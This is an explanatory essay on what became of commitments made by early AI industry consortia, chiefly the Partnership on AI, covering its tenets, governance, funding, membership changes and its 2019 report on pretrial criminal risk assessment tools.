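# What happened to the commitments made by early multi-company AI partnerships

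## The AI partnerships of 2016 to 2018 and how to test a promise

Between 2016 and 2018, technology companies that competed for the same customers and researchers founded several joint bodies to work on artificial intelligence (AI) and remove dangerous material from the internet. The best known is the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016. The founders voluntarily made public promises about how they would develop and use the technology. Governments have since accepted similar promises for far more capable systems, most prominently those the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023. What happened to the earlier promises is therefore evidence of how far the later ones can be trusted.

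A consortium is a standing body that competing companies join by choice, sometimes alongside other kinds of members. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law compels a company to keep. Scholars study both as industry self-regulation, in which companies act jointly "to avoid a common threat or to provide a common good", as the management researchers King and Lenox put it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes self-regulation in AI today as companies setting their own standards and relying on reputation, contracts and peer pressure instead of government enforcement.

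### Why rivals cooperate

Some problems are hard for one company to solve alone. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that until 2018 the AI industry had no reliable, vendor-neutral way to compare the speed of different chips and software. A chip maker can publish its own speed test, but buyers have little reason to trust it until rivals accept it too.

Safety can be a shared problem too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at the AI company OpenAI, explains why. Careful testing takes money and time. If being first to market is valuable, a company that stops to test may lose its lead to one that does not, so each company spends less on safety than it would if it could count on the others to test carefully too. Economists call this a collective action problem. The paper lists five conditions that make cooperation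 more likely: trust between the companies, large gains if all cooperate, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that cheats, and large losses for everyone if all neglect safety. A consortium can plausibly build trust through regular contact, but it has much less influence over the advantage of being first. The argument also depends on that advantage, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield concede that it may not exist, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

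Reputation gives companies another reason to join forces. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so an accident at one firm damages the reputation of the rest, and each firm has an interest in how its rivals behave. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare this shared reputation to a common fishery, which any one user can spoil for all. They cite research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled vehicles, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

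A joint code may also persuade legislators not to act, or influence the laws they write. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in the AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made the harshest version of this case in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), arguing that companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial products. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study dating from 2018, repeats a scholar's warning about "ethics washing", the use of ethical language as a substitute for regulation. Ochigame's evidence includes internal emails and private meetings, so it is more than speculation, but it is one insider's account and the evidence on motive is mixed. In one of the messages, the lab's director recalled that DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had meant the Partnership on AI to be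 much more substantive than "white washing". Whether companies create such a body sincerely or to head off a law, their motive does not determine whether it changes what they do.

Competition law limits how far industry self-regulation can go. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission in the late 1990s, defended legitimate self-regulation in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* but warned that it gives companies a chance, often out of public sight, to harm competitors they fear they cannot beat in the market. Antitrust rules often restrict the penalties an industry body can impose on members who ignore its code for the same reason, as King and Lenox note. Most consortia therefore have to rely on persuasion and embarrassment.

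### What people feared

In 2016 the public worried mostly about what AI might do in the future. DeepMind's software had beaten the world champion at the board game Go that March, and investment in AI start-ups had reached a record of more than $1 billion in one quarter. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, divided the fears into rational ones, chiefly job losses, and irrational or at least premature ones, such as machines that improve themselves beyond human control. He thought the new partnership was partly an attempt to calm both.

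Soon there were actual harms as well as these predictions. Askell and colleagues mention biased data that distorted decisions about credit and criminal justice, facial recognition that eroded privacy, and automatic driving functions that created new risks on the road. In Europe, the British government, the G7 and the European Council all pressed the companies about terrorist propaganda on social media.

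The Intercept lists a series of scandals at technology companies in 2018. In March, news broke that data on more than 50 million Facebook users had reached a political marketing firm, and that Google was supplying the Pentagon with image-analysis software for combat zones. Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police departments came to light in May, Microsoft's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency in June, and IBM's secret work with the New York police on video surveillance in September. All five companies were founders of the Partnership on AI, which was between eighteen months and two years old at the time. The scandals came too late to explain why the companies founded it, but they were an early test of whether it made any difference.

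### The bodies and their neighbours

Three consortia from these years left a record long enough to examine.

- 28 September 2016: the Partnership on AI. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reproduces the founding press release, which promised research and recommended practices on matters such as fairness, transparency and reliability.
- 26 June 2017: the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced in a joint statement that Microsoft (2017) published on its blog. The British Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, welcomed it the same day in the Home Office's *Breaking news* (2017).
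- Early May 2018: MLPerf, a shared test of how fast computer systems can train AI models. According to MLCommons, the early supporters included Google, Intel, AMD and Baidu, along with researchers from Harvard, Stanford and other universities.

Other organisations were publishing promises about AI at the same time, and they are easy to confuse with these three. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association that lobbies governments for its members. Its AI principles of October 2017, summarised in Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles Calling for Industry Responsibility*, combined duties for companies with a request that lawmakers limit regulation. A year later, ITI (2018) described the principles as "our promise" in a submission to the US government that also urged caution before any new laws. The Partnership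 on AI, by contrast, said at its founding that it did not intend to lobby.

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, launched an ethics initiative in April 2016 and released a first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016) for public comment that December. Expert committees wrote it as guidance for people who build AI systems, so it committed no company to anything. Havens (2017), in *Ethically Aligned Standards*, pointed out that it was not a professional code of ethics either. A one-off pledge, such as the White House commitments of 2023, morally binds companies but creates no standing organisation to carry on the work.

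### Four questions

Suppose that several companies selling speech recognition software, which turns speech into text, form a consortium and promise that their products will work equally well for people of every accent. Anyone who wanted to know what came of the promise would need to find out four things.

1. Was there an output? An output is something the consortium publishes or builds, such as a report, a guideline or a database. Here it might be a guideline for testing software on speakers with different accents.
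2. Did companies adopt it? Adoption means that a company changed its own procedures or products to follow the output, for instance by running the accent test before each release and holding back versions that fail.
3. Did the outcome change? The outcome is the change in the world that the members promised to bring about. In this case, people with less common accents would find fewer mistakes in their transcripts.
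4. Did the consortium cause the change? This is the problem of attribution: showing that the change would not have happened without the consortium.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. Engineers may never open the guideline, or they may follow it faithfully and find that it catches the wrong errors. The transcripts may also improve because every company bought better training data, which it would have done without the guideline.

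Evidence also gets scarcer further down the list. Outputs are usually on a website, but adoption happens inside companies, which choose what to reveal. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), for example, scored 16 companies on their pledges using only what the companies themselves had made public, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had done the work but not disclosed it.

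### What makes a promise testable

The four questions can't be answered without knowing what would count as keeping the promise. A testable promise names an act, the actor who will perform it, a date and a measure of success. If the speech companies had announced, "We are committed to speech technology that works for everyone," no set of facts could show that they had broken their word. Anyone could have checked on 1 January 2020 whether they had kept a promise like this one: "By 31 December 2019, each member will publish the error rate of its main product for ten listed accents, using the same public recordings, and the worst rate will be no more than twice the best."

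Real promises tend to be of the first kind. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that the founders hoped "to build new models of engagement, collaboration, and accountability". The sentence has an actor but no date or measure, and it is hard to say what the act would be. The press release from the same day also promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, which a reader can verify by counting.

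More detail does not always make a promise easier to test. The chemical industry's code of conduct contained over 100 management practices, yet its rule on pollution required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. King and Lenox observe that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments also gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. They advise that future pledges state the specific goal and the evidence that would show completion.

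A company that does not yet know which methods work may reasonably leave them out of its promise so that it has room to experiment, but it can still name a result and a date.

### Who would have improved anyway

Even a precise promise leaves open whether the partnership caused any improvement. In the speech example, suppose 40% of members' products passed the accent test before the consortium existed and 60% passed three years later. The members could truthfully announce a rise of 20 percentage points. Testing whether the consortium caused that rise would require a comparison with companies that never joined but were of similar size and sold to similar customers.

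| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Comparable non-members | 35% | 55% | +20 points |
| Estimated effect of membership | | | 0 points |

The non-members' rise is an estimate of how much the members would have risen without the consortium. Subtracting it from the members' rise gives an estimated effect of (60 − 40) − (55 − 35) = 0 points. Comparing only the final figures would have put members 5 points ahead, a lead they already had at the start. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the consortium. Two habits of firms can make that assumption false.

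One is free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of a joint effort without contributing to it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes this temptation among leading AI developers. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, yet each has a strong incentive to cut corners and leave its competitors with most of the cost. Free riding can bias the estimate in either direction. If the consortium's guideline added 10 points to the members' pass rate, and outsiders downloaded it and gained the same 10 points, both groups would rise by 20 and the estimate would be zero even though the guideline worked. If instead the guideline did nothing, but outsiders relaxed because the members' efforts had already improved the industry's reputation, and so reached 45% instead of 55%, the estimate would wrongly attribute 10 points to membership.

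Companies can also free ride as members, by signing the code and skipping the work. If half the members gain 20 extra points from the guideline and the other half ignore it, the average gain is 10. This average fairly measures the effect of membership, but it understates the guideline's effect on companies that follow it.

The other habit is adverse selection, in which firms with poor records join a voluntary scheme for the reputation it confers. King and Lenox warn that where an industry body cannot keep bad performers out, they may join to disguise their performance. Comparing members with non-members at a single point in time will then make the consortium look harmful, because its members started out worse. Comparing changes over time accounts for the different starting points, but not for how the firms would have changed without the consortium. It can overstate the consortium's effect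 if companies join after a scandal and would have cleaned up anyway, or understate it if they join to hide and never intended to improve.

Strong performers can skew the result as well. The top six companies in Wang and colleagues' scores were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, a later consortium of leading AI developers. Membership may have improved their conduct, or the companies that joined may already have had large safety teams and published a lot. The scores cover a single period with no earlier baseline, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. Barnett and King make the related criticism that researchers often infer what an industry body achieved from the problem it could have solved, without measuring conditions before and after it appeared.

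A clean comparison between members of the Partnership on AI and similar non-members is hardly possible, because five of the largest technology companies belonged from the start and few similar firms remained. Timing can sometimes help show whether the Partnership influenced its members. According to The Intercept, in 2018 Microsoft published ethical principles for AI in January, Facebook announced a bias-checking tool in May, Google published its "responsible practices" in June and IBM released a fairness toolkit in September. All four were founders of the Partnership and acted after it began. But three of them also acted after the scandals had started that March, and dates alone cannot show whether the Partnership or the scandals prompted them.

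## The Partnership on AI: its promises, money and members

The founders of the Partnership on AI set out their promises about AI in eight principles called the Tenets. They also made promises about the organisation itself, such as who would sit on its board and whether it would lobby governments. The Partnership has kept most of the promises about itself. It is much harder to judge whether members have kept the Tenets, because few of the principles describe anything a company has to do.

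### The eight Tenets

According to the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" all eight tenets. None contains a date or a measure of success, so none is a fully testable promise. The table therefore shows only whether an outsider could tell if someone had done what each tenet describes.

| Tenet, in brief | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | No. It states an aim and no act. |
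| 2. Educate and listen to the public, ask for feedback and answer questions | Partly. Consultations are visible, but any number would do. |
| 3. Commit to open research and dialogue on the implications of AI | Partly. Anyone can see what members publish, but not what they hold back. |
| 4. Believe that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of people | No. It states a belief. |
| 5. Engage with the business community and include its representatives | Yes. The list of partners shows it. |
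| 6. Maximise benefits and address challenges, for example by protecting privacy, making AI robust and opposing AI that would violate human rights | Mostly no. Opposing an abuse is an act, but the tenet leaves open who decides what counts as one. |
| 7. Believe that people should be able to understand how AI systems operate | No. It states a belief. |
| 8. Strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | No. It states an aim. |

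The fifth tenet is the easiest to check, but it was also easy to meet because businesses had founded the Partnership. The sixth could be the most demanding, since a company that took its words on human rights literally would have to turn some customers away. But the tenet does not specify whether opposition means refusing to sell a product or only speaking against it, and the Partnership describes no procedure for deciding that a member has breached it. Amazon was selling facial recognition to police departments while it had a seat on the board. Some human rights groups consider such technology a violation and Amazon evidently did not, so each could believe that it was upholding the tenet.

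The verbs weaken the promises further. Members only endeavour to uphold the first tenet, which is itself only a statement that they "will seek to ensure" broad benefits. Facebook and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) could both accept such vague language, but accepting it required very little of a company.

### Promises about the organisation

The institutional promises of 2016 are easier to check. The founders said that companies would hold no more than half the board seats, and the bylaws require an equal split, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Six directors from non-profit organisations joined six from the companies, with Google and DeepMind sharing one seat and Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft holding one each.

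The tax filings mostly bear this out, with one possible lapse in 2018. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a page in a database of non-profits' tax returns, lists twelve directors for 2017. Six came from the companies and six from elsewhere, among them Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. For 2018, it lists six company directors and only three others. Yet Terah Lyons, the Partnership's first executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee in April 2018 that representation on the board was equal (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). Either some of the non-profit seats were empty or the filing left people out. The Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists 19 voting members, so an even split is possible only if one seat, such as the chief executive's,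 does not count.

Equal numbers on the board do not guarantee equal influence. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, appears as chair in every filing from 2017 to 2023. The Partnership tries to limit the board's power over findings by having directors approve the overall research strategy but not the conclusions of individual projects.

The founders also said that the Partnership would publish its research under an open licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse a work without asking permission. The Partnership puts its reports and guidelines on its website, where anyone can read them, but there is less evidence that it lets people reuse them. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) carries an ordinary copyright notice.

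They also ruled out lobbying, but only "for the moment", in the words of eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). US charities that lobby must attach Schedule C to their tax return, and the Partnership's 2024 return does not include one. However, tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, which leaves a lot of room for other policy work. The Partnership set up a policy committee in 2023, and in 2025 it helped draft the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. This work fits what Lyons had told Congress, that the Partnership would be a resource to policymakers but not a lobbying organisation. The promise did not stop the member companies from lobbying on their own behalf.

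Outsiders could join, as the founders had promised. The Partnership had over 70 members by October 2018, according to TechNode's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* (2018), and it now has more than 150. Applicants need the board's approval, but the board has admitted critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute.

The founders also promised to work openly. Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* described a platform "that deliberates in public", and eWeek reported that the group would share details of all its discussions and meetings. The Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* includes a timeline of its first ten years that lists many reports, frameworks and meetings but has no public record of the arguments behind them. Outsiders can read the Partnership's conclusions without learning which company objected to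 what. Public deliberation seems to be the institutional promise that the Partnership most clearly missed.

### How the Partnership works

The Partnership began with three working groups, on labour and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fairness, transparency and accountability. Partners chose which groups to join. Each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. The Partnership later added steering committees, including one on media integrity in 2019, one on policy in 2023 and a European one in 2025. Another brings together companies that use AI in their own businesses.

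Partners contribute to guidance that the Partnership publishes in its own name. The Partnership says in its governance statement that it makes independent determinations that no single partner can dictate. Its reports also do not commit the companies that helped write them. For example, the Partnership warned readers of its 2019 report on risk scores in criminal courts not to take it as the view of any particular member. This arrangement makes it easier for employees to speak freely, and it lets companies help write advice they have no intention of following.

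Nothing obliges members to follow the Partnership's guidance. Membership requires no legally binding promises, as The Verge Today (2018) noted when the Chinese internet company Baidu joined, and the Partnership's account of its governance mentions no inspections and no penalty for ignoring its guidance. Competition law, which limits such penalties, may be part of the reason. The Partnership can therefore change a company's conduct only by persuading people, most plausibly employees who sit in a working group and then argue for its guidance at their own company. Their success depends on how senior they are and how much the company would have to give up to follow the guidance.

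Each for-profit partner also makes an annual contribution, while non-profits owe no dues. The Partnership treats its "primary" corporate funding as general donations, which companies cannot reserve for particular projects. This makes it harder for a company to buy research that suits it. The word "primary" leaves room for other arrangements, and the Partnership has announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts.

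### Money and staff

In 2016 the founding companies pledged several years of funding but did not disclose the sum. Tax filings show roughly how much the Partnership received and spent. The figures below are in millions of US dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | +6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | +7.3 | 13.9 |
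| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | −1.1 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | −2.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | −1.4 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | −1.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | +0.7 | 7.2 |

The Partnership took in $17.7 million in its first two years and spent only $3.8 million, because it had hardly any staff yet. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row, using up $7.3 million of its savings, a little over half, before running a surplus in 2024. Its annual spending has stayed between about $7 million and $8.5 million since 2019, while the AI industry has grown enormously.

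Individual companies' dues are not public. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) reported that the Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 for-profit members, which suggested that each paid in the low to mid six figures. Dividing the revenue by the number of companies gives about $350,000 each, but typical dues were probably lower because foundations supplied part of the money and actual revenue fell short of the projection, at $6.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

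The Partnership depends heavily on a few large donors. Its 2024 tax return shows that it received $33.3 million in contributions over the previous five years. About $15 million of this, or 45%, came from donors who had each given more than 2% of the Partnership's total support, a threshold of roughly $700,000. The $15 million counts only the amount each donor gave above that threshold, and it excludes gifts from governments and publicly supported charities. If two or three of these donors left, the Partnership would have to cut its work or find replacements quickly.

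In 2025 companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue and philanthropy provided 47%. Philanthropic funders include the Ford Foundation, which has awarded $550,000 since 2023 according to its *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced another $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders. This mix makes the Partnership less dependent on industry than a trade association, which is typically funded by its members' dues. Companies cannot earmark their contributions, but their simplest form of leverage is to stop paying, and they can still do that. There is no public evidence that a company has ever stopped paying because it disliked a report.

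The Partnership employed 38 people in 2020, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), and 28 in 2024. Lyons left in January 2021. Rebecca Finlay, a board member, took over as acting executive director and became chief executive later that year. None of the eight employees named in the 2020 filing appears among the 19 named for 2024, so the people who wrote the early guidance have mostly not been there to check whether anyone used it.

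### Who joined and who stayed

The earliest detailed list of partners dates from May 2017, when the research institute Data & Society announced that it was joining. The list includes Apple as a founding member, although Apple had been missing from the launch eight months earlier. It also includes OpenAI, the ACLU and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society.

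Sixteen of the organisations that joined that month can be compared with the list in the 2025 annual report. Nine are still listed and seven are gone. Only Intel remains of the five companies in this group. The four that left were the start-up Cogitai, eBay, McKinsey and SAP. The other three departures were non-companies: the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, and two rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch. In this small sample of non-founding members, companies left more often than non-profits, although the best-known departures might suggest the opposite.

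The Partnership on AI's 2025 member list has about 140 names, roughly twice as many as in 2018. Only around two dozen are companies, close to the 23 that Wired counted in 2020, so growth has come almost entirely from universities, foundations, charities and public bodies. The partnership announced 13 new partners in 2025 and added five more in 2026, including MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf speed tests.

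All the founding companies, including Facebook (now Meta), are still on the 2025 member list, as are Apple and OpenAI. Their continued membership is weak evidence of how they behave, because it costs them a tiny share of their income and doesn't require them to do anything in particular. It does mean that the Partnership still has regular contact with people inside these companies.

Anthropic and xAI, two leading developers founded after the Partnership, are not members. Anthropic's absence is slightly surprising because Amodei, its chief executive, was one of the Partnership's first directors. Both companies can follow the Partnership's guidance without joining, since anyone can download it, but they do not take part in the discussions among members, which are the Partnership's main source of influence.

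### Baidu's exit

Baidu joined in October 2018 as the first Chinese member. In the Partnership's announcement, Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI would be incomplete without China, and the Partnership said it would continue to add members there. No other Chinese company had joined by June 2020, when Baidu left.

Baidu played down the break, telling Wired it was "in discussions about renewing our membership", according to the extract in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020). Lyons said for the Partnership that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook, remained committed to the mission and hoped to return in 2021.

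Outside observers suspected that Baidu left for political reasons. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Wired that the issue of China and AI had become "a hot potato" after Baidu joined. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that experts attributed the exit more to tension between the United States and China than to the fees.

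The financial explanation is hard to accept on its own. Even a fee of $350,000 would have been about one dollar in every 44,000 of Baidu's 2019 revenue, which was $15.4 billion. A company cutting costs may well drop a small expense that brings in no income, and June 2020 was an anxious time for most businesses. But if money had been the only reason, Baidu could easily have rejoined when its finances recovered, and it is not on the 2025 list. The political explanation fits the facts better, although it rests on analysts' judgement, not on any statement from Baidu. The Partnership lost its only Chinese AI developer and had not replaced it by 2025.

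### Access Now and the other human rights groups

Access Now, an organisation that defends human rights online, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year. When it joined, it wrote that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. The Partnership could not enforce anything, so some disappointment was likely from the start.

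Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society organisations had an increasingly small role in the Partnership. It had also seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult such groups systematically. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar tools for mass surveillance, and accepted that the Partnership could never adopt that position. It said partners disagreed so deeply that the resulting documents were of little use to it.

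The last of these reasons reflects a conflict of aims more than a failure. A body that includes companies selling facial recognition is unlikely to call for a ban on it, as its handling of that dispute confirmed. The complaint about influence is more serious, because changing corporate behaviour was the Partnership's purpose. Access Now is an advocacy group and saw only one year of the work, but from the inside. The Partnership's own timeline gives the complaint some support, since it lists plenty of reports and meetings up to 2020 but no named company adopting a recommendation until DeepMind in 2022. The DeepMind entry also shows that the situation Access Now described was not permanent.

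Human Rights Watch was still a member when Baidu left in June 2020, according to the DeepLearning.AI summary, but neither it nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation is on the 2025 list. Neither appears to have explained its departure publicly, and they did not necessarily leave in protest. Taking part requires a lot of staff time from a small organisation. Lyons acknowledged this in 2018, when she told Congress that the Partnership was preparing a programme to support civil society organisations because their participation was often voluntary work.

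The Partnership has lost some of its most forceful critics, but other rights groups remain members alongside the companies. The ACLU, the free-expression organisation Article 19 and WITNESS, which helps people use video to document abuses, all appear on the 2025 list. The MIT Media Lab, where staff had debated whether to leave, is also on it.

### Plans for the second decade

The Partnership now says it wants to find out whether promises about AI are being kept. On 6 July 2026, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, the Partnership on AI (2026) announced a public tracker called the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report called *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. Finlay said the responsible AI field has principles but lacks proof.

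Organisations will use the Hub to describe their actions, progress and outcomes. The annual report will assess whether those actions have had real-world results. A working group of partners and independent outsiders will guide the method. The public will not have access to the Hub until spring 2027. The Partnership gave no date for the first edition of the report, and there is no sign of one so far.

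Both will form part of a strategic plan for 2027 to 2031. The Partnership adopted the plan in 2026 and promised the full text for August. The outline centres on trust in the AI "value chain" (the organisations that build, supply and use AI systems), with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. It mentions five strategic priorities without naming them and contains no targets that anyone could check in 2031.

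The Hub could fill a gap in the evidence on adoption, but organisations will write their own entries, so a company can leave out commitments it has dropped or avoid scrutiny by not taking part. The Partnership named two early contributors, BBC StoryWorks, which makes films for clients, and a series on AI at the think tank New America. Neither develops AI models. Some partners are also helping to pay for the project, so the annual report may have to judge organisations that fund it.

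The Partnership has already used a method that avoids part of this problem. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study in which Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya examined for the Partnership how well 13 providers of large AI models document the effects of their products. They chose which practices to examine and reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. A company cannot avoid that kind of review by declining to fill in a form. If the annual report uses the same method and compares what named companies promised with what they did, it will be a much harder test than the Tenets were.

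## Court risk scores and facial recognition

The Partnership's sixth tenet commits members to oppose AI that would violate human rights. In 2019 and 2020 the Partnership examined two technologies that critics said did so. It concluded that software for scoring criminal defendants was unfit for deciding whom to jail. It also explained facial recognition but made no recommendations about it. Several founding companies sold facial recognition, and none sold the court software.

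### Scoring people before trial

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many American courts use cash bail, a sum that defendants lose if they fail to return to court. Most Californians who post bail go through a bail bond company, which typically keeps a fee of 10% of the bail even if prosecutors never file charges, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). People who cannot pay often stay in jail until their case ends.

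A pretrial risk assessment tool gives judges another basis for deciding whether to release a defendant. It uses patterns in the records of earlier defendants to turn facts about the person, such as criminal history, into a score. The score estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and courts usually group scores into brackets such as low, medium and high. Most of these tools are far simpler than the neural networks behind modern AI.

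Reformers liked the idea because a defendant's risk would matter more than their money. In October 2017 a group of 11 judges and a court executive recommended it for California (Los Angeles Times, 2017), and the legislature passed Senate Bill 10 the following year. The law would have abolished cash bail, released most people accused of misdemeanours, and kept those accused of the most serious violent crimes in jail. Judges would have used a risk tool for most cases in between, according to LAist's *Prop 25 Fails*. California Penal Code's *Section 1320.24* (2019) left the Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, to write rules on checking the tools' accuracy and dealing with bias.

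### The ten requirements

The Partnership started work on the California bill in 2018 and then widened its study to the whole country. In April 2019 it published the *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which VentureBeat described as its first research report. Staff wrote it with suggestions or direct drafting from about 30 to 40 of the more than 80 partners. The report carries the Partnership's usual disclaimer about members' views. Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed, so outsiders cannot tell whether any founding company helped to write it.

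The Partnership set ten minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly:

1. The training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict.
2. Developers must measure statistical bias and reduce it.
3. A tool must not merge separate predictions, such as missing court and being arrested again, into one score.
4. Users must be able to understand the predictions and how the tool makes them.
5. The tool must show how uncertain its predictions are.
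6. Judges, lawyers and court staff must attend training on the tool's limits.
7. Policymakers must make the policy choices, such as which score counts as high risk.
8. Outside researchers must be able to examine the design and the training data.
9. Courts must keep records that let defendants check and contest their scores.
10. Jurisdictions must publish independent audits of the tools they use.

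The first requirement is probably the hardest to meet. Nobody has a complete record of who committed a crime, so toolmakers use arrests instead. But police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession much more often than they arrest white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. A tool trained on those arrests will rate Black defendants as higher risk because of this difference in policing. The Partnership knew of no tool whose makers had a tested method for correcting this.

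Even perfect data would not settle the second requirement, because fairness has several conflicting definitions. Suppose a tool labels people as high or low risk. In both of the groups below, 60% of people labelled high risk are later arrested, as are 20% of those labelled low risk. Each label therefore means the same likelihood of arrest in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
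| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Not arrested again | 60 | 72 |
| Not arrested again, but labelled high risk | 20 | 8 |
| Share of harmless people labelled high risk | 33% | 11% |

People in group A who would have stayed out of trouble are three times as likely to get the damaging label. When arrest rates differ between groups, a toolmaker generally cannot make the labels mean the same thing for each group and also make these errors equally common. The Partnership treated the choice between these two goals as a matter of law, policy and ethics as well as statistics.

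Judges can also misread a score that is statistically sound. They might reasonably assume that the top level of a five-level scale means a risk above 80%. The Partnership cited a study of one tool in which only 35% of defendants at the top level missed court or were arrested again.

The Partnership described its requirements as "largely unfulfilled" and did not believe any existing tool would meet proper standards on all ten. It relied on expert judgement rather than tests of each product, partly because most toolmakers disclosed too little for a full evaluation. Almost all the experts it consulted agreed that the tools were not ready for use in detaining people without an individual hearing. Members disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify such detention.

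The Partnership accepted that courts might use scores to release more people automatically. For decisions to detain, it gave governments a choice between suspending the tools until they were fixed and paying for the data and research needed to improve them.

### Ochigame's account

Rodrigo Ochigame was at the MIT Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, saw part of the drafting, and thought it served the industry. In November 2018, according to Ochigame's article in The Intercept, Partnership staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Judicial Council about Senate Bill 10. Research at the lab had led Ochigame and several colleagues to oppose risk assessment tools altogether, but the draft set out conditions for deploying them. One colleague warned in an internal email that the statement would "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting the problem as a technical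 one that better data could solve. Another wrote that the ACLU and MIT gave the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it.

After these objections, staff added a sentence noting that many experts thought it unjust to detain anyone on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession". That December the group urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to withdraw the lab from the Partnership, and Ochigame proposed a public statement and a rival alliance. Ito partly agreed and complained to a hedge fund chairman that the industry members "water down stuff we try to say", but the lab stayed.

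The report published four months later was much harsher than the draft Ochigame described. The Partnership made the individual hearing a general principle and gave governments the option of suspending the tools. It also urged legislators to compare the tools with other reforms, not only with cash bail, and warned that officials might set standards that were easy to meet. The Media Lab's objections may have contributed to the change, though many civil rights groups were making similar arguments. *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, which Upturn submitted with several other organisations, called for substantial changes to the proposed court rules.

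Ochigame's complaint about legitimacy is better supported. A list of minimum requirements for responsible deployment implies that some tool could eventually qualify, so supporters of the tools could welcome it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had published the formula for a leading tool, the Public Safety Assessment, issued its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) within days of the report. It agreed with the Partnership's principles and called the recommendations "an important step forward", but it did not address the finding that no existing tool would meet the requirements.

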